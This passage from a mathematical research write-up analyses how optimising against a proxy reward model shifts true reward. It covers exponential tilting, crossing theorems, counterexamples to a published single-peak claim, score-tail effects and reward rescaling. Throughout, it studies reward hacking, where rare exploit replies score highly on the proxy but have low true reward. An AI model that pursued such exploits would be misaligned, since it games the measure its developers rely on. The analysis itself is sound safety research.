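| 7 | 5.18 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.96 |

Up to the peak, the prediction is too low. By λ = 7, the predicted gain is almost one point, but true reward has fallen below its starting value, and G(λ) approaches −1 as λ grows further. The correlation at λ = 0 is an average over pairs of replies from the base policy. Hardly any of those pairs include an exploit, but the tilt changes which pairs are common.

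Sargood and colleagues prove that true reward rises if the proxy predicts it with a mean squared error below Var₀(V), once the two rewards have the same average, but only for λ below some positive threshold. A positive base covariance is enough for the same conclusion. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.0009 and Var₀(V) is 0.09, so the error is a hundredth of the bound, but true reward still falls below its base value from λ ≈ 6.7 onwards.

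Another of their results relates the base correlation ρ to the KL divergence between two tilted policies. Suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one policy is tilted by each with the same small strength s. The KL divergence of the policy tilted by true reward from the one tilted by the proxy is then about s²(1 − ρ). In the example, λ ≈ 7 corresponds to s = 2.1, where the formula predicts a divergence of 0.02 nats but the actual value is 0.73.

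Making exploits rarer delays the gold curve's fall only a little. If their base probability drops from one in 10,000 to one in a million, with good replies making up the difference, ρ rises to 0.99995, but the peak only moves from λ ≈ 4.14 to λ ≈ 6.5, and the curve still falls towards −1 after it. This can happen at correlations as close to 1 as we like, because making the exploits rarer brings the correlation closer to 1 without preventing the fall. If the correlation is exactly 1, true reward is a rising straight-line function of the proxy and the gold curve can't fall. Similarly, a strongly negative correlation doesn't rule out an eventual rise. Reversing the sign of every true reward in the example gives a correlation of −0.995 and a gold curve that falls at first, then rises towards +1.

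The exact gain formula can be inaccurate in the same way when it is applied to base samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated proxy gains from base-policy replies and found that the estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. But an estimate can settle before the sample includes a rare exploit. If a sample had the right mix of ordinary and good replies but no exploits, the formula would predict a true reward of 0.99 at λ = 7, where the actual value is −0.05.

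Khalaf and colleagues produced a similar reversal with text from a real language model. They generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and set true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring replies, where true reward fall as the proxy score rose. Under both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, expected true reward first rose and then fell. When the disagreement covered only the top 5% of replies, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks a reply from the top 5% about 92% of the time, since the chance that all 50 samples miss it is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. The researchers built in the disagreement by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real reward models fail like this, but it shows that disagreement in a small share of base replies can make expected true reward fall.

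## Which regression shapes give steady gains, plateaus or a rise followed by a fall?

The covariance formula gives the direction of the gold curve at a single λ. A theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin shows that the shape of m constrains the whole curve, whatever the base policy's distribution of scores. For any height c, G crosses the horizontal line at c no more often as λ increases than m does as u increases. If they cross it equally often, their upward and downward crossings come in the same order.

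A crossing means passing from one side of the line to the other, so touching the line and turning back doesn't count. *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019), which applies the theorem to interest rate curves, counts crossings the same way.

### Counting crossings

Subtracting c from the formula for G gives

G(λ) − c = (1/Z(λ)) Σ_u p₀(u)(m(u) − c)e^(λu).

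Z(λ) is positive, so G is above c exactly when the sum is positive. If the scores are nonnegative integers, the sum is a polynomial in x = e^λ with coefficients p₀(u)(m(u) − c). By Descartes's rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. These coefficients change sign exactly where m crosses c.

In the eight-reply example, m takes the values 3, 5, 7 and 2. At c = 4.6 the polynomial is

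−0.64 + 0.16x + 0.432x² − 0.052x³,

with two changes of sign. The gold curve makes both crossings, going up through 4.6 at λ ≈ 0.11 and down through it at λ ≈ 2.14. At c = 4, m again crosses twice, but the gold curve starts at 4.50, already above the line, and crosses only once, at λ ≈ 2.65. The other crossing is at λ ≈ −0.56, where the tilt favours low scores. The theorem counts crossings over negative λ as well, and developers only ever see the positive half.

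The same limit holds for scores that aren't whole numbers. Let H(λ) be the sum, and suppose its coefficients change sign k times. If k = 0, all the non-zero terms have the same sign, so H is never zero. Otherwise, let s be a number between two scores where the sign changes. Multiplying H by e^(−λs) doesn't move its zeros, and the derivative of the product has coefficients p₀(u)(m(u) − c)(u − s). The factor u − s flips the signs below s and keeps those above, which removes one sign change and leaves the others. By induction, the derivative has at most k − 1 zeros. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the product, so the product, and therefore H, has at most k zeros.

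At large λ, the term with the highest score outweighs all the others, so H ends with the sign of m − c at the top score. If G makes all k crossings, counting back from this final sign shows that they occur in the same order as m's.

Karlin's theorem is more general than this. It replaces e^(λu) with any *totally positive* kernel K(λ, u), which means that if we take any k increasing values of λ and any k increasing scores, the k × k matrix of K values never has a negative determinant. For the exponential and k = 2, the determinant is

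e^(λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) − e^(λ₁u₂ + λ₂u₁),

which is positive because (λ₂ − λ₁)(u₂ − u₁) is positive. According to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007), the idea of total positivity came from Schoenberg, who was studying kernels that never add changes of sign.

If a kernel's determinants meet the condition only up to size k, the guarantee covers only functions that change sign at most k − 1 times, as *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains. The exponential kernel meets the condition at every size. Karlin also proved a converse, which *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Characterizing Finite Discrete Distributions* (2025) uses. Under mild conditions, a kernel that never adds sign changes must have determinants of constant sign at each size. Exponential tilting and its relatives therefore have a guarantee that other ways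 of favouring high scores may lack.

### Steady gains

If m never falls as the proxy score rises, G never falls as λ rises. This is because m crosses each horizontal line at most once, upwards, so G can also cross each line only once, upwards. G rises at every λ unless m is the same at every score.

The pair formula for the slope gives the same result, since no pair of scores then contributes a negative term. Statisticians have long known this result for a wider class of distributions. In *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied families in which the ratio of any two members' probabilities moves in one direction as the observed value increases. Tilted policies are such a family, because p_λ₂(u)/p_λ₁(u) is proportional to e^((λ₂ − λ₁)u).

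The argument also bounds the rate of gain. If m rises by at least a for every extra point of proxy score, then m(u) − au never falls, so its gold curve, G(λ) − aE_λ[U], never falls either. Each extra point of expected proxy reward therefore adds at least a points of expected true reward, however strong the optimisation. Similarly, if m never rises by more than b per point of proxy score, G never rises by more than b per point of expected proxy reward.

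The result also implies that if the gold curve of an ideal tilted policy falls anywhere on a single prompt, m must fall somewhere on that prompt. Noise in the proxy can explain the fall only if it makes higher-scoring replies worse on average than some lower-scoring ones.

### Plateaus

A regression that rises and then stays flat never falls, so its gold curve can't fall. The curve approaches the flat level from below as tilting shifts probability away from the lower scores. For example, let the scores have a standard normal distribution, so that tilting moves their mean to λ and keeps their variance at 1. Let m(u) = u up to a score of 1, and m(u) = 1 above that. The last column of the table uses the same m, except that it drops from 1 to 0 at scores above 6.

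| λ | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) | G(λ), flat above 1 | G(λ), with the drop above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the flat regression, going from λ = 2 to λ = 4 adds six nats of KL divergence and raises true reward by 0.08. A developer who stopped at λ = 3 couldn't use the gold curves to tell the two regressions apart. The base policy scores above 6 about once in a billion replies, so ordinary samples wouldn't reveal the drop either. A measured plateau is therefore weak evidence about what stronger optimisation would do.

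A plateau in a gold curve is a slow approach to a limit, because the curve cannot be exactly flat over a range of λ unless m is constant. G has a convergent power series around any λ with Z finite on both sides, and such a function is constant everywhere if it is constant on any interval.

### A rise followed by a fall

If m rises to a peak and then falls, it crosses any horizontal line at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. The gold curve G therefore can't have a valley, because near the bottom of a valley it would cross a horizontal line downwards and then upwards, which is the wrong order. G must rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a single peak and then fall. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) treats this question for ratios of integrals in general, and G is such a ratio, with denominator Z(λ).

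The gold curve must eventually fall if the tilted policy exists at every λ and the base policy can produce scores beyond the peak of m, where m is lower. Let L be the value that m decreases to at the highest scores. Just below those scores, m is still above L. At large λ the tilted policy puts almost all its probability there, so G rises above L at some point and must then come back down toward it.

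The sign of the base covariance, Cov₀(m(U), U), therefore determines the shape of the gold curve. If it is positive, the curve rises to a single peak and then falls. If it is zero or negative, the curve falls as soon as λ rises above zero.

The same regression m can produce a rise followed by a fall or only a fall, depending on the base policy. In the example with ordinary replies, good replies and exploits, true reward peaks at λ ≈ 4.14. A developer whose base policy had already been tilted that much would see only the fall.

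When the top score u* has positive probability, G tends to m(u*) as λ grows. The value of m at the next score down determines whether G approaches this limit from above or below. In the eight-reply example, m is 2 at the top score and 7 at the next score down, so at large λ the gold curve falls towards 2 and exceeds it by about 45e^(−λ).

The crossing theorem sets an upper limit on the number of crossings, and G often has fewer. For example, m can dip without G dipping, because a tilted policy spreads over many scores and averages the dip with the values around it.

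### When every reply has its own score

A neural reward model rarely gives two different replies the same score, so m(u) is usually the true reward of the single reply that scores u, and m jumps up and down from one score to the next. A horizontal line may cross the graph of m very many times, so the theorem alone rules out almost no shapes for the gold curve.

The classification still works if we smooth m a little, because the tilt barely distinguishes between replies whose scores differ by much less than β. Divide the scores into bins of width δ and move every reply's score to the middle of its bin. The ratio between any two replies' weights changes by a factor of at most e^(λδ), and a reweighting of this size can move at most a fraction tanh(λδ/4) of the probability. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible true reward, G(λ) therefore changes by at most

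Rδ/(4β).

With β = 0.1 and bins 0.02 wide, this margin is 5% of the range. Even if the binned regression never falls, the gold curve can still dip, but by no more than twice the margin, because it may lie above the binned curve at one optimisation strength and below it at a higher one. Halving β doubles the margin, so stronger optimisation requires finer bins to keep the same accuracy.

### Khalaf and colleagues' theorem

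Khalaf and colleagues make the much stronger claim that expected true reward has at most one turning point, which would make most of this classification unnecessary. They convert each proxy score to its percentile among the base policy's replies and treat true reward as a function of that percentile. This function plays the role of m. Their Theorem 1 applies to methods with one adjustable setting, such as n in best-of-n, that shift probability towards higher scores as the setting increases. It assumes that true reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere. They give exponential families as an example, so the claim covers exponential tilting.

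A corollary then sorts gold curves into four regimes by the slope of true reward at the two ends of the percentile range.

| Slope at the lowest percentile | Slope at the highest percentile | Predicted regime |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Monotonic improvement |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking, a rise and then a fall |
| Down | Up | "Reward grokking", a fall and then a rise |
| Down | Down | Immediate decline |

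If the theorem were true, developers could stop worrying about the middle of the regression. Practically any m would meet its conditions, because boundedness is mild and non-negativity is no restriction, since adding a constant to true reward moves the whole gold curve up without changing its shape.

The proof starts from the slope of the gold curve. For exponential tilting this is

G′(λ) = E_λ[h_λ(U)], with h_λ(u) = m(u)(u − E_λ[U]).

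Because m is non-negative, h_λ changes sign at most once as u increases, from negative to positive, at the current average score. The proof then applies Karlin's theorem to conclude that G′ changes sign at most once as λ increases.

Karlin's theorem is about averaging one fixed function under different policies, but h_λ changes with λ because the average score moves. If we fix the function at h_λ₀, the theorem applies to the curve λ ↦ E_λ[h_λ₀(U)], but that curve agrees with G′ only at λ = λ₀. Each value of G′ therefore comes from a different curve, and the theorem does not limit how often G′ changes sign.

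The argument would also rule out the pattern it is meant to explain, a rise followed by a fall. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs as well as limiting the number of sign changes, so if it applied here, G′ could change sign only from negative to positive, and expected true reward could only fall and then recover. In the three-kind example, expected true reward rises and then falls, and adding 1 to every true reward makes the example meet the theorem's conditions.

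### Counterexamples

Let the scores have a standard normal distribution again, and let m(u) = 1 + cos u, which always lies between 0 and 2. Averaging the cosine over a normal distribution with mean λ and variance 1 gives

G(λ) = 1 + e^(−1/2)·cos λ ≈ 1 + 0.61 cos λ.

The theorem's conditions all hold, but expected true reward oscillates between 1.61 and 0.39 indefinitely, with a turning point at every multiple of π. The example also shows how tilting smooths a regression. If cos 3u replaces cos u, the oscillations in m keep the same amplitude, but the amplitude of those in G falls to about 0.01.

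A counterexample to the theorem needs only four scores, so it doesn't have to rely on an artificial regression like an endless wave. Let the base policy give scores u of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities proportional to exp(−1.5u²), and let m at those scores be 0, 1, 0 and 1.

| λ | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 18.2% | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 0.18 |
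| 3 | 15.4% | 69.0% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| 12 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0.99 |

The tilted policy moves up through the scores one at a time, so expected true reward rises, falls and rises again. The gold curve crosses 0.5 three times, as m does, which is the most crossings Karlin's theorem allows. True reward slopes upwards at both ends of the score range, so a developer who checked only the ends would expect monotonic improvement. If they relied on that and stopped at λ = 6, they would get less than half of the true reward available at λ = 3.

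Best-of-n, the paper's main example, fails in the same way. Write u for the percentile as a fraction between 0 and 1, so that the winner's percentile has density nu^(n−1). Then −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. If m(u) = 1 + cos(log(−log u)), expected true reward works out to about

1 + 0.52 cos(log n + 0.30).

It falls to a low point near n = 17, climbs to a peak near n = 396 and reaches another low point near n = 9,200.

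### The test at the low end

The corollary's test has a separate flaw, which appears even when m has only one peak. Let the percentile u be uniform on [0, 1], and let m rise linearly from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 0.2, then fall linearly to 0 at u = 1. True reward slopes up at the low end and down at the high end, so the corollary predicts a rise followed by a fall.

The base covariance is −0.05, however, so the gold curve falls immediately, from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.44 at λ = 1 and 0.24 at λ = 5. Even best-of-2 lowers expected true reward from 0.5 to 0.4. The gold curve peaks near λ = −2.9, where the tilt gives more weight to low scores.

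For a triangular regression that peaks at a, the base covariance is (2a − 1)/12, so the gold curve rises at first only if the regression peaks above the median score.

The error comes from treating the initial policy as if it were concentrated at the lowest scores. At λ = 0 the policy is the base policy, which spreads over all scores, so every part of m affects the initial slope. The test at the high end is sound for large λ, because the tilted policy then concentrates at the highest scores. Turning the triangle upside down produces the opposite error. The corollary predicts a fall and then a recovery, but true reward rises from the start.

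Khalaf and colleagues repeat the theorem in the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 presentation without adding a condition on true reward. They call a method greedy if it becomes more likely to choose high-scoring replies as its setting increases, and they still claim that the gold curve of any greedy method has at most one extremum.

### What remains true

The conclusion that the gold curve has at most one turning point is correct if m rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This assumption about m is natural when a proxy is a good guide over most of its range and fails at the top. It also holds in Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic experiment, where true reward equalled the proxy score except among the highest-scoring replies. Because the assumption is about the regression, it needs checking for each proxy and each base policy.

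The corrected classification depends on the shape of m and the sign of the base covariance. The table assumes that m isn't constant and that the tilted policy exists at every λ.

| m(u) as the proxy score rises | Base covariance | Gold curve as λ rises from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | Positive | Rises throughout |
| Rises, then stays flat | Positive | Rises to a plateau |
| Rises, then falls | Positive | Rises to one peak, then falls |
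| Rises, then falls | Zero or negative | Falls throughout |
| Falls, then rises | Negative | Falls to one low point, then recovers |
| Falls, then rises | Zero or positive | Rises throughout |
| Turns more than once | Any | May turn more than once |

Much the same rules hold for best-of-n, because its weight u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) log u), which is an exponential tilt with log u as the score. The relevant base covariance is then between m and log u.

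Best-of-Poisson needs a little more work. If μ is its Poisson rate, its density is (1 + μu)e^(μ(u−1)), the derivative of ue^(μ(u−1)) with respect to u. Integrating by parts gives

G(μ) − c = (m(1) − c) − ∫ u·e^(μ(u−1))·m′(u) du.

When m rises and then falls, −m′ is negative and then positive. The separate term at u = 1 can add one more sign change, back to negative. The exponential version of Karlin's theorem therefore allows at most an upward crossing followed by a downward one, so the curve has no valley.

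The proof doesn't apply to soft best-of-n, whose gold curve is an average over random pools of n replies. An average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks.

When m turns more than once, the theorem still limits how often G can cross each level, but this is weaker than a limit on turning points. A curve that rises in steps, with a small dip after each one, can turn many times while crossing any one level at most three times. If the scores are normally distributed and m is smooth, G has no more turning points than m. With variance 1, G′(λ) equals E_λ[m′(U)], the average slope of m under the tilted policy, and *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* includes the fact that such an average changes sign no more often than the function being averaged.

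### Several prompts

These rules apply to one prompt at a time, and only some of them still hold for the average over prompts. If m never falls on any prompt, no prompt's gold curve falls, and neither does the average. But averaging curves that each have one peak can produce a curve with several. Suppose prompt A is the three-kind example and prompt B is the same except that its proxy scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Prompt B's gold curve then has the same shape, stretched along the λ axis so that it peaks at λ ≈ 41 instead of 4.1.

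| λ | G on prompt A | G on prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −0.91 | 0.23 | −0.34 |
| 40 | −1.00 | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.96 |

The average rises, falls, partly recovers and falls again, although each prompt's regression has a single peak. A second peak in an averaged gold curve therefore doesn't prove that m changes direction more than once on any prompt. The proxy's scores may just be more spread out on some prompts than on others.

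## How does the spread of proxy scores change the curve when the regression stays the same?

With the regression fixed, the base policy's distribution of proxy scores determines which scores the tilted policy produces as λ grows, and how widely those scores spread.

Take standard normal scores first. As in the plateau example, tilting moves their mean to λ and leaves the width alone, because e^(−u²/2)·e^(λu) equals e^(λ²/2)·e^(−(u−λ)²/2). It follows that

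G(λ) = E[m(λ + Z)], where Z is standard normal.

The gold curve G is the regression m smoothed by a bell curve. When the proxy scores have standard deviation 1, G(λ) is a weighted average of m, mostly over scores within two points of λ, so a sharp corner in m becomes a gentle bend in G. If the standard deviation is σ, tilting shifts the mean score by λσ² and the KL divergence is ½λ²σ². Doubling σ therefore quadruples both at the same λ.

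Uniform scores behave differently because they have a maximum. If they lie between 0 and 1, the tilted density is proportional to e^(λu), which falls by a factor of e for each β that u drops below 1. At large λ, almost all replies score within a few β of 1, so G depends almost entirely on m in that range.

Exponential scores, by contrast, spread out under tilting. If their mean is 1, the tilted density is (1 − λ)e^(−(1−λ)u), another exponential distribution with a larger mean. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so both grow as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1 the density can't be normalized, so no tilted policy exists.

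| Base scores | Average tilted score | Standard deviation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | λ | 1 | λ²/2 |
| Uniform on [0, 1], large λ | about 1 − 1/λ | about 1/λ | about log λ − 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1, λ < 1 | 1/(1 − λ) | 1/(1 − λ) | λ/(1 − λ) + log(1 − λ) |

### One regression, three gold curves

Let m(u) = u up to a score of 3 and m(u) = 6 − u above it. Expected true reward equals the proxy score up to 3, then falls by one point for each extra point of proxy reward. The next table combines this regression with three base distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1.

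| Base scores | λ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Average score at the peak | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −1.73 to 1.73 | no peak | no peak | no peak | approaches 1.73 |
| Standard normal | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.20 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 1.79 | 0.22 |

With uniform scores, the policy never reaches the scores past the corner, where expected true reward falls, so the gold curve rises throughout. With normal scores, the gold curve peaks at λ = 3 by symmetry. True reward at the peak is 2.20 rather than 3 because the tilted policy spreads over scores on both sides of the corner.

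For exponential scores, write s for the average tilted score. Since m(u) is u minus twice the excess over 3,

G = s − 2s·e^(−3/s),

which is largest at s ≈ 1.79. The policy's average score is then far below 3, but 19% of its replies already score above 3, some of them far above, and raising λ further adds more to the losses there than to the gains below. The base policy is also much closer to trouble at the start. It exceeds 3 about once in 20 replies, compared with once in 740 for the normal base.

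Part of the contrast comes from the exponential scores' higher mean. Shifting them down by 1, so that all three distributions have mean 0, moves the peak to λ ≈ 0.58, at a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, with a gain of 0.53. That is still only a quarter of the gain under normal scores, at about a ninth of the KL divergence.

The standard deviation is a poor summary of how the spread of proxy scores affects the curve, because tilting depends on the upper tail. Suppose that 99.9% of replies have standard normal scores and the other 0.1% have scores centred on 8 with the same standard deviation. The overall standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.03. But the tilt multiplies the odds of the rare group by e^(8λ), so it makes up half of all replies by λ ≈ 0.86. At λ = 1, expected true reward is −2.0, compared with 0.98 for the purely normal base. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes a theoretical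 counterexample of this kind, in which rare replies with extremely high scores dominate an average and reverse the direction of an effect.

### The upper tails of real proxy scores

Scores from current reward models appear to have lighter tails than an exponential distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes an exponential tail as far heavier than the score distributions in its experiments. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores for a small model's work on competition mathematics problems. In nine further cases, it found that the bulk of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% well.

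Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts from a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed with a longer tail at the low end, so the upper tail may be a little thinner than a normal distribution's.

These checks cover only part of the range that matters, because the highest of 16,000 normal scores is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. A tilted policy is centred there at about 7 nats, and assuming a normal upper tail beyond that point is an extrapolation.

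The same limit affects gold curves that researchers compute by reweighting samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies exponential tilting to pools of 8,192 replies per prompt. If the scores are standard normal, a pool contains on average about 11 replies scoring above 3 but only about 0.26 scoring above 4. Past λ = 3 or so, the calculation increasingly describes the few best-scoring replies in the pool instead of the full base policy. The KL divergence computed from the pool can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, however large λ gets.

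### The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues summarised their measured gold curves, for reward models trained on a larger model's judgements, with two short formulas. Both use d = √KL. With A and B for the fitted coefficients, which the paper calls α and β, the gain in gold reward is

d(A − Bd) for best-of-n, and d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula is exactly what exponential tilting produces when scores are standard normal and the regression is a downward-opening parabola, m(u) = au − bu². The average of U under the tilted policy is λ and the average of U² is λ² + 1, so

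G(λ) − G(0) = aλ − bλ².

Since λ = √2·d, this equals d(√2·a − 2b·d), so A = √2·a and B = 2b. A reflects how fast true reward rises with the proxy score near the base policy's average, and B how sharply the relationship bends.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold curve peaks at λ = 5, where the KL divergence is 12.5 nats. The typical proxy score at the peak is 5, and about 3 in 10 million base replies score higher. A sample of ordinary size would contain none of those replies. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which would stop short of this peak.

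The match also depends on the scores being normally distributed. With exponential scores of mean 1 and the same parabola, the gold curve peaks at λ = 0.6 and 0.58 nats, and it is no longer a parabola in d. A good fit to d(A − Bd) is therefore evidence about the regression and the score distribution together, and doesn't by itself show that m is a parabola.

The formula also describes best-of-n, while the derivation is for tilting. For normal scores, the two give similar results. The winner of 1,000 draws has an average score of 3.24 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while a tilted policy at the same KL divergence, 5.91 nats, averages 3.44 with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n gets less proxy reward, but its narrower spread puts fewer samples at the extreme scores where the parabola bends down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward rises by 2.28 under best-of-n and 2.26 under tilting.

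The growth of proxy scores under best-of-n sampling gives a partial check on whether they are normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* proves that with normal tails the best of n scores grows like σ√(2 log n). The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so proxy reward should be nearly linear in d, curving very slightly upwards. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores were roughly linear in d at high KL divergence, but their best-of-n curves bent slightly downwards, enough that a straight line fitted badly. An upper tail somewhat thinner than normal would produce this bend.

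The reinforcement-learning formula can't describe a tilted policy near d = 0, because its slope, A − B − B log d, grows without limit as d approaches 0. By the square-root law, a tilted policy's gold curve starts with slope √2·ρσ_V against d, which is finite whenever the rewards have finite variance and tilting is possible at small λ.

Nor can any other policy follow the formula to zero if true reward is normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain then satisfies

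gain ≤ KL/t + tσ_V²/2 for every t > 0.

With the best choice of t, the right-hand side is σ_V·√(2·KL), which equals √2·σ_V·d. The formula's gain per unit of d is A − B log d, which exceeds √2·σ_V when d is small enough.

Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope, but it extrapolated much worse to high KL divergence. They also tried a power law, d(A − Bd^γ), but it needed an extra coefficient, and the best fits had small γ, where it closely resembles the logarithmic form. Their formula is best used as a summary of the measured range away from zero.

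In that range, with normal scores, a regression that behaves like u(a − b log u) at high scores gives nearly the same formula, because smoothing barely changes a function that bends so slowly. But Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and followed the policy through training, so their policies may not have been close to tilted ones.

Measured curves may not distinguish between the two formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the logarithmic formula to models trained directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in d fit about as well as the logarithmic formula.

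### What happens when a developer rescales the proxy?

Multiplying every score by a positive constant c moves the policy at tilt strength λ to λ/c. The peak therefore shifts along the λ axis but keeps its height and its KL divergence.

Replacing U with g(U), where g is strictly increasing but nonlinear, has a larger effect than a linear rescaling. Replies that had the same score still do, so level-set invariance still holds. But tilting now weights each reply by e^(λg(U)), so the tilted policies pass through different score distributions, and the gold curve can change even when plotted against KL divergence.

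The example with ordinary replies, good replies and exploits shows how much the spread of proxy scores changes the curve. Ordinary replies still score 0 and good replies still score 1, while the score of the exploits varies.

| Score of exploits | λ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

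The ranking is the same in every row, and all three curves eventually fall to −1. When the top of the scale is compressed, the tilt replaces ordinary replies with good ones before exploits take over. Stretching the top far enough removes this initial rise. If exploits scored 1,000, for example, the base covariance would be negative and true reward would fall from the start. Compression is useful here because the proxy is wrong at the top. If the top-scoring replies were the best ones, compression would delay the gains.

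Best-of-n gives the same result in all three rows because it uses only the ranking. Converting scores to percentiles, which are uniformly distributed, changes the policy under exponential tilting, so Khalaf and colleagues' comment that working with percentiles loses little generality is right for best-of-n but not for tilting. Their result that best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy at the same expected proxy reward also relies on uniform scores. With normal scores, best-of-Poisson with a rate of 1,000 is almost the same as best-of-1,000, which needs 5.91 nats to reach an average score of 3.24, while tilting needs 5.25.

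#### Percentiles

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) deliberately use the percentile conversion in *InfAlign*. They scored 100 replies to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a single λ optimises some prompts harder than others. Replacing each score with its percentile among the base policy's replies to the same prompt makes the scores uniformly distributed for every prompt, so a given λ produces the same KL divergence on all of them. The gold curve then depends only on how true reward varies with the percentile.

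Converting scores to percentiles also means that a given β shifts the policy much less. Balashankar and colleagues trained with β between 0.01 and 0.09. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy for percentile scores has an average percentile of 99 and a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. With standard normal scores, the same β would put the policy's average score 100 standard deviations above the original mean.

In practice, they estimated percentiles from 100 base replies per prompt. Every reply that beats all 100 gets the same score, whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. If that top group makes up about 1% of base replies, the ideal policy can't go much past log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and its true reward levels off at the group's average. This protects against rare exploits, but it also ignores any rare excellent replies that the proxy could have picked out.

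#### Sigmoids and ceilings

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference score from the proxy score to get u, then use log(1/(1 + e^(−u))) as the reward. This function is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens out above it. In their example, two replies beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, tilting by the raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

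For standard normal scores, with the reference at 0 and the regression that peaks at 3, this rescaling moves the gold curve's peak from λ = 3 to about λ = 62. Much of that shift is a change of units, but the peak also rises from 2.2 to about 2.6 and occurs at 5.0 nats instead of 4.5. Going beyond 3 raises the rescaled score only slightly, so the tilted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 1 and fewer of them overshoot.

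Wang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning at several penalty strengths, and the transformed scores gave better win rates at a given KL divergence. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the untransformed scores did worse at high KL divergence. Relabelling the λ axis can't explain the improvement, because the two curves differ at equal KL divergence.

A ceiling is a cruder rescaling because it gives every score above it the same value. In the example with exploits, a ceiling at 1 groups good replies with exploits. The average true reward of that group is 0.998, and the gold curve rises towards that value without falling. A lower ceiling would give good replies the same proxy score as ordinary ones.

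Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared reward-shaping methods while training a two-billion-parameter model with PPO. Lowering the reward ceiling or raising the KL coefficient reduced proxy reward and raised the win rate. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores beat its starting point in 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons, while the model trained on a sigmoid of centred scores did so in 71%.

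Two of Fu and colleagues' other rescalings are linear in the score at any given moment. Dividing by the running range gave a win rate of 67%, while dividing by the running standard deviation gave 0.03%. A range spans several standard deviations, so dividing by it shrinks the scores more, as a smaller λ would. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weaker optimisation, which a larger β would also provide. Fu and colleagues also say that large rewards destabilise the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic, so some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the shape of the ideal gold curve.

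## Which kinds of proxy error make true reward fall?

A developer seldom knows m(u) but often has some idea of how the proxy goes wrong. Write the proxy as

U = V + X,

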